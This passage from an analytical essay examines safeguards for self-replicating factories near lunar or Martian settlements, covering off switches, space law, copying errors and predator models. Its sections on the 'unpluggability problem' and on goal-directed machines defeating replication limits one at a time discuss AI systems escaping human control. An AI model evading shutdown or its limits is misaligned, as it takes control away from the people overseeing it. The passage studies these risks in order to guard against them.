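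The 2006 version of the guidelines puts more weight on avoiding self-replicating machines altogether. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. He argues that manufacturing doesn't need one because a factory of specialised machines could do the work, and any machine taken out of it would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. He thinks responsible organisations could make their systems very safe, but a determined group could build a dangerous replicator on purpose, though with considerable difficulty.

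The guidelines are voluntary. Jacobstein is somewhat hopeful because private laboratories followed the US rules on genetic engineering even though the rules were optional for them. Legislators have shown less interest in replicators. Freitas and Merkle report that a 2003 US House bill called for a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines, but that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

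### Whether people could still switch them off

NASA's group expected people to keep more direct control. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a signal, sent from Earth on a special channel, that could cut the main power to one factory, a group of them, or all of them. The group thought cutting the power would be fairly easy because a factory generates it in one place, whereas every cell in a living body produces its own energy. It was more worried about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might become almost impossible to control once there were many of them.

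For these smaller machines, the group considered building predators that would take the others apart. It argued that a steadily growing supply of predators could hold back an exponentially growing population if the predators destroyed machines much faster than the machines copied themselves. Like the settlers' own defending machines, the predators would have to start early. Machines might also be designed to lose the ability to copy themselves when they detected too many others nearby.

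If machines copy themselves until they receive a stop signal, a broken receiver or a jammed channel will leave them copying. Barlow proposes making them stop unless they receive permission to continue. Every 100 years, his first colonies would ask Earth "Shall we continue?", and if 1,000 years passed without a positive reply, they would order all the others to build no more probes. Near a settlement, the interval would have to be much shorter. If the machines doubled every 90 days and needed permission every 30, their number could grow by at most 26 per cent after the settlers last agreed. A broken antenna would then stop the copying even when nothing else was wrong, which would be inconvenient but safe. The machines would also need a way to recognise a forged or recorded reply.

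Both methods assume that the machines will not tamper with the switch. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss what NASA's group called the "unpluggability problem". The group first asked whether designers could build in an off switch that a self-replicating machine could never bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It then asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable such a switch.

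The group concluded that a machine would probably need at least four abilities to prevent people from switching it off: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and changing its own structure. The group did not establish whether all four would be enough, and it called for urgent research on the question.

This gives designers a useful test, but a self-replicating factory would probably fail it, because the factory must inspect and rebuild itself to make repairs, and AI systems now routinely write programs. The group also doubted that hard-wired rules would help, since a machine that could repair its own wiring could change it. Leaving the rules out of the machine's description would not solve this, because a machine might in principle copy itself by examining its own body. The group thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent self-replicating machine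 would behave well, though it hoped that people could teach one right from wrong.

### Combining the safeguards

The case for built-in limits is strongest when several safeguards work together. If three independent safeguards each failed once in 100 times, all three would fail together only once in a million. But many safeguards share weak points, so a single fault in the main computer could disable the counter, the error correction and the permission check at once. A better design would combine different kinds of barrier, such as leaving out the assembler, requiring an imported chip and giving the settlers control of the power supply.

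Ellery and Eiben doubt that it is safe to let the machines learn and evolve under guidance, and write that "partial control is no control" because it gives a false sense of security. That seems too strong for a settlement, where even a safeguard that only slowed the machines could give people time to respond. But none of these safeguards would restrain a hostile sender, who could leave them out. The table gives the other main strengths and weaknesses. Its hardware entries describe working equipment, but no one has tested any of these safeguards in a factory that copies itself from raw material.

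| Safeguard | Fault it stops | Fault it does not stop | Tested in hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld materials | Continued copying after supplies end | Stockpiling, theft or a new local source | No |
| Generation limit | Growth beyond a set number | A failed or reset counter | No, though core memory flew on Apollo |
| Error-correcting codes | Random changes in the instructions | Shared faults and original design mistakes | Yes, widely in spacecraft |
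| Fixed neural weights | Learning new behaviour on site | Planning by a large network with fixed weights | Only in a two-neuron robot circuit |
| Receive-only radios | Pooling of computing power by radio | Signals by light, marks or other means | Not in self-replicating machines |
| Broadcast instructions | Copying after the transmitter goes off | Recorded instructions or a captured transmitter | Partly, in remotely operated LEGO robots |
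| Machines without an assembler | Copying by a machine on its own | Someone supplying the missing equipment | Not in self-replicating machines |
| End nodes | Further spread from a finished site | A change in the instruction not to build probes | No |
| Remote power cut | Continued work after a stop signal | A broken receiver or a separate power source | In ordinary equipment only |
| Regular permission to copy | Growth when people are silent or cut off | A forged or recorded reply | Not in self-replicating machines |

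## The case for keeping replicating machines away from settlements

Built-in limits work only if the machines' builders include them and get them right. Settlers who have no say in the design might prefer a simpler rule that no self-replicating machine may come near them. The best-known argument for such a rule comes from a dispute about aliens.

### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

In 1980 the American physicist Frank Tipler argued that intelligent aliens do not exist. He reasoned that an advanced civilisation would eventually launch a probe that copied itself at each star and sent the copies on to others. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* reports his estimate that such probes would explore the Galaxy within about 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so the probes should have arrived long ago, but nobody has found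 one.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983, starting from the premise that unchecked machines stop multiplying only when they run out of matter. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they reckoned that such probes should already have begun to consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials. Designers could try to limit the copying, but a mutation might disable the limit. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that they feared a mutated line might wipe out its makers' home world. Any civilisation able to build such machines would foresee these dangers, so it would build none and would destroy any it found, and the absence of probes would show only that civilisations are careful.

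Machines could consume a galaxy even if they copied themselves slowly. The Galaxy's stars weigh roughly 10^41 kilograms, which is 10^36 times the mass of a 100-ton machine. Since 10^36 is about 2^120, one machine would need 120 doublings to reach that mass, or one every 17,000 years over two million years. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Sagan and Newman. Even machines that took ten years to double, the slowest pace considered earlier for a lunar factory, would double more than a thousand times faster than this. Spreading fast enough would be harder, because machines starting from the centre would have to travel at about a fortieth of the speed of light to reach the edge within two million years. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did, and their conclusion depends on it.

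Wiley notes that Tipler had already answered part of the argument in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman were criticising. Tipler conceded that machines might mutate or multiply in ways their makers did not intend. But he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they could build in restrictions on reproduction that living things never evolved.

Wiley thinks the two sides disagreed mainly because they imagined different builders. Tipler's supporters pictured a civilisation far ahead of ours, whose highly intelligent probes would notice when one of their copies was dangerously abnormal. Sagan and Newman's supporters pictured a civilisation slightly ahead of ours that recklessly added self-replication to an otherwise ordinary spacecraft. Wiley sides with Tipler, at least for very advanced aliens. But the first settlements on the Moon or Mars would have to deal with machines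 from builders of the second kind, so his defence of Tipler does little to show that the settlers would be safe.

As an explanation for the absence of aliens, Sagan and Newman's argument has a serious weakness. It needs every civilisation to make the same choice, an assumption that critics call the "monocultural fallacy". Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how few exceptions it would take. In his model, once machines overrun a galaxy, they spread outwards from it and never stop. If X is the expected number of outbreaks that would have reached a given galaxy by now, including any that began there, the chance that it has escaped them all is

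P = e^(−X)

If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have appeared 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would have been enough to overrun half the Universe by now.

Destroying other civilisations' machines might not help much either. Kipping cites work by the astronomer Duncan Forgan, who found that predator probes generally do not reduce the prey population meaningfully. Wiley suggests this is because the prey spread out in all directions at full speed, and a predator that starts later can catch up in only one of them. Predators would have better odds on the Moon, where the prey couldn't flee so far.

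The argument can serve as advice to settlers even if the whole Universe doesn't agree to it, because only those who could land machines near the settlers need to show restraint. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford gave similar advice in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of replies to Tipler from March 1982. He expected cosmic rays to alter the machines' instructions until some competed with their makers for raw materials, or even attacked the home world. He therefore thought a wise society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (about a thousand light years) of home, where it could have some control over them.

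Michaud, a former American diplomat, instead saw distance as some protection. In a 2013 essay on interstellar probes, he wrote that if people lost control of an intelligent probe, it would at least be very far away. He still ended by warning designers not to let such machines reproduce. Distance does little to protect a settlement, which may be close to the machines even though it is far from their makers.

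### Giving up the technology

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed a broader form of restraint in a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He proposed what he called relinquishment, under which people would stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and stop pursuing the knowledge behind them. His precedent was the United States, which had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. He also doubted that people could escape the danger by leaving Earth, because it might follow them. Demis Hassabis made a similar point to Elon Musk twelve years later.

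Ellery cites Joy's essay as an example of a fear magnified "out of all proportion", though he accepts that engineers have to address it. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to give up machines that can copy themselves and build almost anything, because they would be too valuable. He therefore prefers to control how the machines spread. He also argues that uncontrolled copying is not wrong in itself. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccines carried by viruses that spread on their own, although nobody has shown that these would work in the wild.

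Ellery's argument has some historical support, since governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while knowing what a war would do. Letters in Physics Today suggest that cost might deter people even when fear does not. Tipler estimated that a slow interstellar probe would cost 3 to 30 billion dollars. Michael Gerver, a physicist at MIT, replied that the chance of any species spending so much on a project that would take 10,000 years to pay off might be less than one in ten billion. But a factory on the Moon could repay its owners within their lifetimes, so this reluctance would not protect a settlement.

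A narrower form of relinquishment seems more realistic. People could keep building factories in space, including some that copy part of themselves, and give up only unsupervised copying near a settlement. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that advanced AI would choose slow, controlled replication that others could audit, because it would consider uncontrolled replication a major risk. That is a guess about hypothetical civilisations, so it offers no assurance that a company building a factory in a hurry would take the same care.

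### What a ban would need

To ban self-replicating machines, lawmakers would first need to define them, and the obvious definition, anything that can copy itself, would also cover a successful settlement. In his letter to Physics Today, the physicist Jonathan Katz described a space colony as a self-reproducing machine with people among its parts. A reader of Michaud's essay made the same objection to his warning, pointing out that a colony can found other colonies. If the law exempted any system that included people, an owner could avoid the ban by hiring one person to press a button.

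A limit on closure would also be easy to get around. If the law banned factories that could make 90 per cent or more of their own mass, a company could build one that made 89 per cent and stockpile the missing parts.

Regulating the act of copying might work better. A rule could require the consent of the people living nearby before anyone starts building a second factory. Compliance would be easier to check, because anyone with a camera can see a second furnace being built, while no inspector can prove that a general-purpose factory will never copy itself.

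Inspectors could do some of this work from orbit, because machines give off heat. Ellery cites an estimate by Robert Freitas that runaway replicators on Earth would warm the whole planet by at least 4 °C within two years, which would be easy to detect. NASA's seed factory would give off about 1.7 megawatts, so a satellite with a good infrared camera could probably count such factories on the Moon. Infrared images would not show what the factories were programmed to do, so inspectors would also need access before launch to check that the software exactly matched an approved version. That check would be quick, but it would not catch flaws missed when the software was approved.

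A ban might achieve little without inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which followed the American decision that Joy admired, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

Finally, every power able to land machines would have to agree. This is difficult but not hopeless, because there are still few of them. By 2025 only five countries had soft-landed a spacecraft on the Moon, and only the United States and China had operated rovers on Mars. Partial agreement would also help a settlement more than it helps Sagan and Newman's explanation. Suppose 20 factories land near a settlement, each with a 1 per cent chance of escaping control. X is then 0.2, and by the formula in Kipping's model the chance that none escapes is about 82 per cent. If a ban reduces the number of landings to five, the chance rises to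 about 95 per cent. These percentages are illustrative and assume that the remaining factories are no more likely to escape than the others, but those who refused to sign might be the least careful or the most hostile.

### What space law already provides

Governments could allow the machines to land under supervision instead of banning them. The Outer Space Treaty, which more than 110 countries have joined, provides part of the basis for this.

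Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own missions. The country must authorise and continuously supervise what the companies do. A government that licensed a seed machine would presumably have to supervise the later copies too, since they would be part of the same activity. But the treaty does not define supervision, so a regulator might claim that reading the company's annual report is enough.

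Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it on the Moon or Mars. Settlers from another country who cut a digger's power cable could therefore be breaking the law, even if it was digging up their only ice. Jurisdiction over the digger's copies is less clear, because the rule applies to objects launched into space and a copy made on the Moon from lunar iron was never launched. Under the same article, being in space does not affect who owns an object, including one built there, so the copies would probably have an owner, but it is doubtful that any country would have to register them.

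Article IX requires countries to act with due regard for one another's interests. A country must consult others before going ahead with an activity it has reason to believe would cause harmful interference, and a country that expects to suffer interference can ask for consultations, but this gives no country a veto. The article also forbids harmful contamination of other worlds, which governments have applied mainly to microbes and organic material. A lawyer could argue that a spreading population of machines is contamination too, though no court has considered the argument.

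Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to a right of inspection. It opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other countries that have joined the treaty. Visitors must give reasonable notice and avoid disrupting normal operations. To use this right, the settlers would need a government to appoint them as its representatives. The article does not mention access to software. Access is also reciprocal, so the factory's owners could ask to visit the settlement's air plant.

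The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, add the idea of a safety zone. Others are expected to give notice and coordinate within this area around an operation to avoid harmful interference. More than fifty countries had signed by 2025, but China and Russia had not, and the Accords are not legally binding. A settlement could announce a zone around its ice and power plant. But a factory's owners could announce one too, and because a zone's size depends on the operation inside it, theirs could grow each time the factory copied itself. Zones are also meant to be temporary, which is a problem for a permanent settlement.

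The rules for preventing biological contamination offer a better model for quarantine. COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, sorts missions by where they are going and what they will do. Most missions to the Moon need little more than documentation. An ordinary Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Samples from Mars must stay sealed on Earth until scientists have sterilised them or shown they are safe. Michaud sees such protocols as a precedent, because people have already accepted limits on exploration to protect life that may not exist.

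A similar system could sort machines by their ability to copy themselves. A digger that could not make parts would need only a declaration. A factory that made some of its own parts would need an inspection, and one that could complete a copy would have to stay at a remote site until it passed its tests. The comparison has limits. COSPAR's policy is voluntary, although the major space agencies generally follow it. Unlike microbes, machines also have owners, who would lose money if a quarantine were extended by a year.

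More recent initiatives address other problems. The European Commission's draft Space Act of June 2025 covers debris and collisions, cybersecurity and environmental effects. In August 2025 a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising new kinds of space activity that existing rules don't clearly cover. Operating a self-replicating factory seems to be one of these, so that process could be used to set conditions on copying, though the order itself sets none.

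None of these treaties, principles and policies requires an operator to declare that a machine can copy itself, to limit the number of copies or to get the neighbours' consent. The Outer Space Treaty's duties of supervision and consultation could support such rules, but governments would have to write them.

### What the settlers could do themselves

Settlers could take some precautions without waiting for governments. The costs below are rough illustrations for a settlement of 300 people, 150 of them workers. They are based on assumed values and the earlier estimates, and do not come from any published study.

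The cheapest precaution is to inspect the machines before they land. The settlers could require engineers of their choosing to inspect each cargo at the factory on Earth before it could use their landing site. If each cargo took two people four weeks and six cargoes came each year, the work would occupy about one full-time inspector. Few people in a community of 300 would be able to check a factory's software, so it makes sense to hire the inspectors on Earth. Refusing a cargo would be a greater burden than inspecting it, because the settlers would have to wait for a replacement. On the Moon it might arrive within months, but on Mars they would have to wait for the next launch window. If the same ship carried medicine, they would be under pressure to accept a doubtful machine. They could avoid this by requiring essential supplies to travel separately, but that would mean paying for more launches.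 Inspection would not stop a sender from landing machines elsewhere without asking the settlers.

Distance would protect the settlement from a factory that only spread outwards, but moving the first factory ten times as far away would delay its arrival by only six or seven doublings. Copies of NASA's seed standing side by side would fill a circle 10 kilometres in radius after about 15 doublings and one 100 kilometres in radius after about 21. Distance would not stop machines that could drive, since a rover travelling at 10 kilometres an hour would cover 100 kilometres in ten hours.

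Hauling goods from a distant factory would add to their price. The settlement would use about 92 tonnes of oxygen a year. If it bought all of this from a factory 100 kilometres away, in loads of 2 tonnes, the 46 round trips would take about 920 hours of driving, or half of one person's working year. The settlement could afford that, but the choice of site might be a larger expense. Near the lunar poles, a factory kept away from the settlement's ridge might have to work on poorer ground with less sunlight. If it could run only half the time, it would take twice as long to produce the same amount. Its owners would probably want compensation, or would look for a settlement with lower standards.

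Under staged permission, the factory would first work for a trial period without copying itself. It could then build one copy, but would need the settlers' approval before building another. Even one copy would matter to a settlement this small, because two of NASA's seed factories would use 3.4 megawatts, more than the 3 megawatts that 300 people would use at 10 kilowatts each.

The settlers would have time for a careful check. If a factory contained 50 machines and each took eight hours to examine, one person could finish in ten working weeks. If the factories doubled every year and the settlers added a six-month pause after each doubling, there would be 16 factories after six years instead of 64. Sixteen could still produce 1,600 tons of goods a year, more than 5 tons for each settler, so the owners would bear most of the loss from waiting. They would press for quicker approval, and after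 several clean inspections the settlers might stop looking closely.

The last precaution is to have life support and power that no visiting machine can control. It would be the most expensive precaution, but the only one that would still help if machines arrived without permission. The air plant would need its own power supply, hand-operated valves, a store of spare parts and no data link to the factory. Full independence would take 3 megawatts, or about 300 small reactors of 10 kilowatts each. A reserve for survival alone would be much cheaper. If 1 kilowatt per person were enough for air, water and heat, 30 reactors would be sufficient, provided the settlers ate stored food instead of crops grown under lamps.

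At 0.7 kilograms of dry food per person per day, a 90-day store for a settlement on the Moon would weigh about 19 tonnes. On Mars, where help could take almost three years to arrive, the store would weigh about 230 tonnes. The settlers would also have to run the reserve plant regularly to make sure it worked. If that took three full-time workers, it would use 2 per cent of the workforce.

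## Whether copying errors would produce dangerous machines

Settlers would have less need for quarantines and reserve plants if every copy behaved like the first machine. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that copying errors would make some machines dangerous, while Frank Tipler trusted engineers to prevent this. The risk depends on how often harmful errors would occur and whether they would spread.

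### What machines would need in order to evolve

Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution. Things must multiply, they must produce offspring like themselves, and the copying must sometimes be inexact. If the resulting differences let some machines make more copies or last longer, machines with those differences will make up a growing share of the population.

A self-replicating factory meets the first two conditions by design, so preventing evolution means preventing inexact copying. Error-correcting codes help, but they protect only the stored instructions. Freitas and Merkle quote nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint had not changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist they also quote, compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without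 any change in DNA. A lathe with a slightly inaccurate screw might cut the same error into the next lathe's screw. Checking every new screw against a gauge from Earth would keep the fault from being passed on.

Changes could also spread between machines that are not parent and copy, much as bacteria exchange DNA. In 1989 Merkle advised designers not to give self-replicating systems anything like sex, because sex is a major mechanism of evolution. Factories that shared software updates would be doing something similar, and one faulty update could reach all of them in a day.

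### Why most errors break a machine

A random change to a complicated machine usually makes it worse. If a copying error gives a gear 41 teeth instead of 40, the gear will no longer mesh properly with its neighbour. The extra tooth would be useful only if other parts changed to match, and all those changes are unlikely to happen by chance at the same time.

Eric Drexler has argued that organisms and machines differ fundamentally in how well they tolerate uncoordinated changes. In a summary quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, he writes that systems able to evolve must regularly tolerate such changes and occasionally benefit from them. Yudkowsky adds that organisms reached their present form through small steps, each of which worked, so there tend to be similar designs that also work. Engineers can go straight to a design that any small change would break.

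Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* objects that evolution acts on the stored instructions, so a rigid machine could still evolve if small changes in its instructions produced other workable machines. If the plans list the size of every part separately, one wrong number spoils one part. But if every part's size depends on a single number, such as the width of a shaft, changing that number could produce a different machine whose parts still fit together.

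Freitas and Merkle think designers could avoid the problem by leaving out the ability to build whatever a plan describes, since a machine doesn't need that ability to copy itself. But it is much of what makes a self-replicating factory worth buying.

### Errors that remove a limit

Most copying errors stop a machine from working, but a factory can work without its generation limit. A single error can disable the limit by breaking one part and leaving the rest intact. It doesn't need to improve anything or coincide with other changes.

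Suppose 1,024 factories have reached their limit and stopped copying themselves, but another has a broken counter and keeps doubling every year. After ten years its descendants are as numerous as all the others. An error could equally well make a factory stop copying itself too early, but its line would then end.

An error could also spread by making a factory put more of its output into copying itself. If normal factories put half their output into goods and doubled in number every two years, a factory that put everything into copying might double every year. If one factory in a thousand had this error at the start, its descendants would equal all the others in number after about 20 years. Both examples are hypothetical and do not come from a published study.

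Cancer works in a similar way. Ellery describes it as evolution within the body, which favours cells that have lost their repair mechanisms. Losing one kind of DNA repair can raise a cell's mutation rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

Self-replicating factories might lose their quality checks. Kowald (2016) points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that such checks take time and extra machinery. A factory that skipped them could copy itself faster at first, so selection might favour the factories that made the most mistakes.

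### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley thinks the risk is small, even for machines that explore the whole Galaxy. They would need about 10^11 copies, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He therefore puts the risk of a "cancerous" probe at about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer, before allowing for any advantage of engineering over evolution. If a person's risk is 40 per cent, the risk of a cancerous probe is about 4 in a million.

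The comparison assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing a cell. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call this assumption incorrect because a probe would probably have complex software and many parts that each correspond to a cell. A dividing human cell copies about 12 billion bits of instructions in its DNA, while the description of NASA's seed factory runs to 272 billion bits, and the factory then has to build furnaces and motors from it.

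Wiley also assumes that the machines would catch and repair errors at least as well as the body does. Cells check their DNA as they copy it, fix most of the mistakes, and often destroy themselves if they can't. The first self-replicating factories might have much weaker defences. Peto's paradox, which Ellery mentions, shows how much these defences matter. Within a species, larger and longer-lived animals get more cancer, but there is no sign of this link across species. Whales have far more cells than mice but not correspondingly more cancer, so the number of cell divisions is a poor guide to risk when bodies are built differently.

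The third assumption is that selection has no more time to act on machines than on cells in a body. A tumour almost always dies with its host, and the host's children are born without it. A faulty line of machines has no host, so it can survive and pick up further faults for as long as it keeps copying itself.

Wiley's more general argument, that engineers can do better than evolution, doesn't depend on the cell count. His example is computer memory, which refreshes every bit many times a second and still makes very few uncorrected errors. Nicholson and Forgan agree that designers could protect machines as well as nature protects organisms, and possibly better. But the memory example concerns stored data, and it is weak evidence of how accurately one furnace can build another.

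### The risk near a settlement

Let p be the chance that one act of copying produces a machine that works but has lost a limit, and let n be the number of copies. If errors are independent and p stays the same, the chance of at least one such machine is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a probability p of containing a particular error, the chance that all n copies are free of it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a million copies, roughly the number in Ellery's plan for the whole Moon, the chance of at least one such error is about 0.1 per cent if p is 10^-9 and about 63 per cent if p is 10^-6.

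Making fewer copies greatly reduces the risk. With p at 10^-9, a mission of 10^11 copies would almost certainly produce a dangerous machine, and probably about a hundred. By Wiley's method, a million copies would carry only a ten-billionth of a person's cancer risk. But that result depends on the same assumptions as his original figure, and p matters as much as n in the formula.

Error rates for data can be used to estimate p roughly. Ellery and Eiben write that spacecraft systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in 10^9, and that one in 10^15 would be desirable for a population of up to a million machines. If the generation limit depends on 1,000 bits, and a change to any one of them disables it, then p is 1,000 times the error rate per bit. The table uses this relationship as an illustration and doesn't come from their paper.

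| Wrong bits | p | Chance in 1,023 copies | Chance in a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^9 | 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 10^-9 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10^15 | 10^-12 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The first row probably overstates the danger, because at one wrong bit in 10^9, each copy would have about 272 wrong bits in its whole description, and many copies would not work at all. But the table leaves out faults that pass from machine to machine through the hardware.

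If the factories are as large as NASA's, ordinary growth would threaten the settlers long before copying errors did. After five copies, the factories would use as much power as 1,000 settlers, and the chance of a harmful error by then would be 5 in a million, even with p at 10^-6. A million factories, about the number at which one harmful error would be expected, would cover more than 11,000 square kilometres. Copying errors matter more if the machines are small and numerous, or if the settlers rely on a generation limit to stop growth elsewhere on the Moon.

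### Machines that eat other machines

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what could happen if copying errors turned some probes into predators that took other probes apart for material. He wanted to know whether this would leave so few probes that it could explain why nobody has seen one.

He simulated 500 stars, with probes travelling between neighbouring ones. Leaving out the travel, his equations for each star are

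dR/dt = b₁R(1 − R/K) − d₁RP

dP/dt = b₂RP − d₂P

R is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and K is the largest number of prey that one star can support. The b terms set how fast each group multiplies, and the d terms set how fast it dies. Prey multiply until they run short of resources or predators catch them, while predators can multiply only by eating prey.

In Forgan's standard case, each star could support 20,000 prey (K), but with his values the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. The predators therefore reduce the prey by 95 per cent, but about half a million remain across the network. Forgan also varied the growth rates, K and the flow of probes between stars. In some runs the numbers kept rising and falling, but large numbers of prey always survived. He told Universe Today, for its article *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying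 Each Other*, that this seemed to hold however "hungry" he made the predators.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one important assumption. Foxes starve without rabbits because they can't eat grass, but a mutant probe would probably still be able to mine. Their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

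Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants. The originals multiply at rate α and turn into mutants at rate B. The term with β describes the originals' losses to the mutants, and the term with δ describes the mutants' gains from eating them. The mutants also multiply at rate A by using raw material, and they die at rate γ. If A is greater than γ, the mutants can grow without prey. Their numbers rise until they destroy the originals faster than the originals can multiply. The originals die out, and the mutants keep growing exponentially at a similar rate.

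Neither model uses data from real machines, and both assume that predators can arise. Still, their results suggest that settlers shouldn't count on mutant machines to keep the others in check. Forgan also notes that taking another probe apart would probably need less energy than mining. A machine that used other probes for raw material might also use the settlement's equipment.

Chen and colleagues advise against designing a probe to stop gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise the originals as its own kind. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both. The result might be a predator that eats only the originals, and the population would then stop growing exponentially. They count that as a failure because they want the probes to keep spreading. Settlers would want the spread to stop, so the advice doesn't carry over to them, though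 the warning about linked functions does.

### Machines that slowly fail

Kowald expects copying errors to end a line of machines. He starts from ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein, so they also build parts for new ribosomes, and a faulty ribosome can produce faultier ones. Below a critical level of accuracy, the faults grow with each generation until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above that level, where the error rate stabilizes.

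For machines, Kowald uses what he calls a toy model. A probe's working condition after n generations is

S(n) = q^n

where q is the share of its function that survives each copying. The time needed to make the next copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition below which copying stops. With a 5 per cent loss per generation and S_d at 10 per cent, the line collapses after 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home. All this can happen without a single changed bit in the software.

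Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid the collapse, but he doubts they would want to. Extra accuracy slows copying, and nobody alive at the launch would see the benefits thousands of years later. This reasoning is weaker for a factory on the Moon, which could go through dozens of generations while its owners were still alive.

Kowald's error catastrophe would also come too late to stop machines from overrunning a settlement. Suppose the first copy takes a year and every machine loses 5 per cent of its function in each round of copying. By Kowald's formula, the population would reach 1,024 after about 13 years, compared with ten years without errors, and a million after about 38 years, compared with 20. To stop the growth at four machines, they would have to lose more than half their function in each round.

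The models of Forgan and of Chen and colleagues suggest a danger from too many working machines, but in Kowald's model the danger is that the machines fail after settlers have come to rely on them for oxygen. All the factories would descend from the same seed, so they might fail at around the same time, and replacing one with another from the same line wouldn't help. A kill switch wouldn't prevent this, but an independent air plant would help with either danger. The settlers would have some warning, because by Kowald's figures the tenth round of copying would take 70 per cent longer than the first.

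Both dangers could arise in the same population. Kowald assumes that all the machines decline at the same rate, but some would copy more accurately than others. If the more accurate machines left more descendants, selection would slow or even stop the decline.

### How to measure the chance of a harmful error

Engineers could find p most directly by making many copies and counting those that worked but ignored their limits, but this is impractical for large factories. By the same formula, they would need about three million copies without a harmful error to be 95 per cent confident that p was below 10^-6, and about three billion for 10^-9.

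Engineers could instead estimate p in stages. They could copy the instructions billions of times in realistic radiation to measure how many errors the codes miss. They could then put random errors into a simulated factory and count how often it kept working but lost its limit. Multiplying the rate of missed errors per copy by the share of random errors that had this effect would give the part of p that comes from the instructions.

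Faults passed on through the hardware would need a separate test. Engineers would have to let a real factory copy itself for several generations and measure the parts against standards the factory had not made. If the faults levelled off, the factory would be above Kowald's critical level of accuracy. Nobody can run this test yet, because no factory has copied itself from raw material.

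## Whether intelligent machines would keep to their limits

A copying error removes a limit only by chance, whereas a goal-directed machine can search for the limit that blocks its objective and learn from failed attempts.

Safeguards that work well against accidents may work badly against a machine that plans to get around them. Three independent safeguards will rarely all fail by chance, but such a machine could defeat them one at a time. Factories that run the same software also tend to reach the same conclusions, so if one found a way around its replication counter, the others probably would too.

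### Which machines would have goals

Some self-replicating machines would have no goals in this sense. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) sorts AI-run probes by what they can do without people. It defines an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own agenda. The simplest probe, the Explorer, does not meet this definition because it carries out a mission that people planned in advance and makes only parts for which it already has instructions. A more ambitious type, the Founder, uses local resources on a large scale, for example to build a habitat before people arrive.

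A seed factory that followed fixed plans would be much like an Explorer and share its weakness. Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer's expected performance falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like those in its training data. A factory that has to handle boulders and burst pipes with no engineer on site needs more adaptable software, so its owners have a practical reason to choose the goal-directed kind. Hein and Baxter also note that a probe that can manufacture things has more possible actions than one that can't. They have better telescopes in mind, but a new tool could also help a machine get past its limits.

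### Why many goals would favour more copies

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, which he calls instrumental convergence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine is more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and has more energy, material and copies of itself.

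Suppose a factory's only goal is to deliver 10,000 tons of metal as soon as possible. Each year it can make either 100 tons of metal or one copy of itself, the rate NASA's group assumed for its seed. If it never copies itself, the job takes 100 years. If it and its copies only make more copies for the first six years, the resulting 64 factories can then finish the job in about a year and a half. The factory therefore has a reason to multiply even if nobody instructed it to, because doing so finishes the job more than 92 years sooner.

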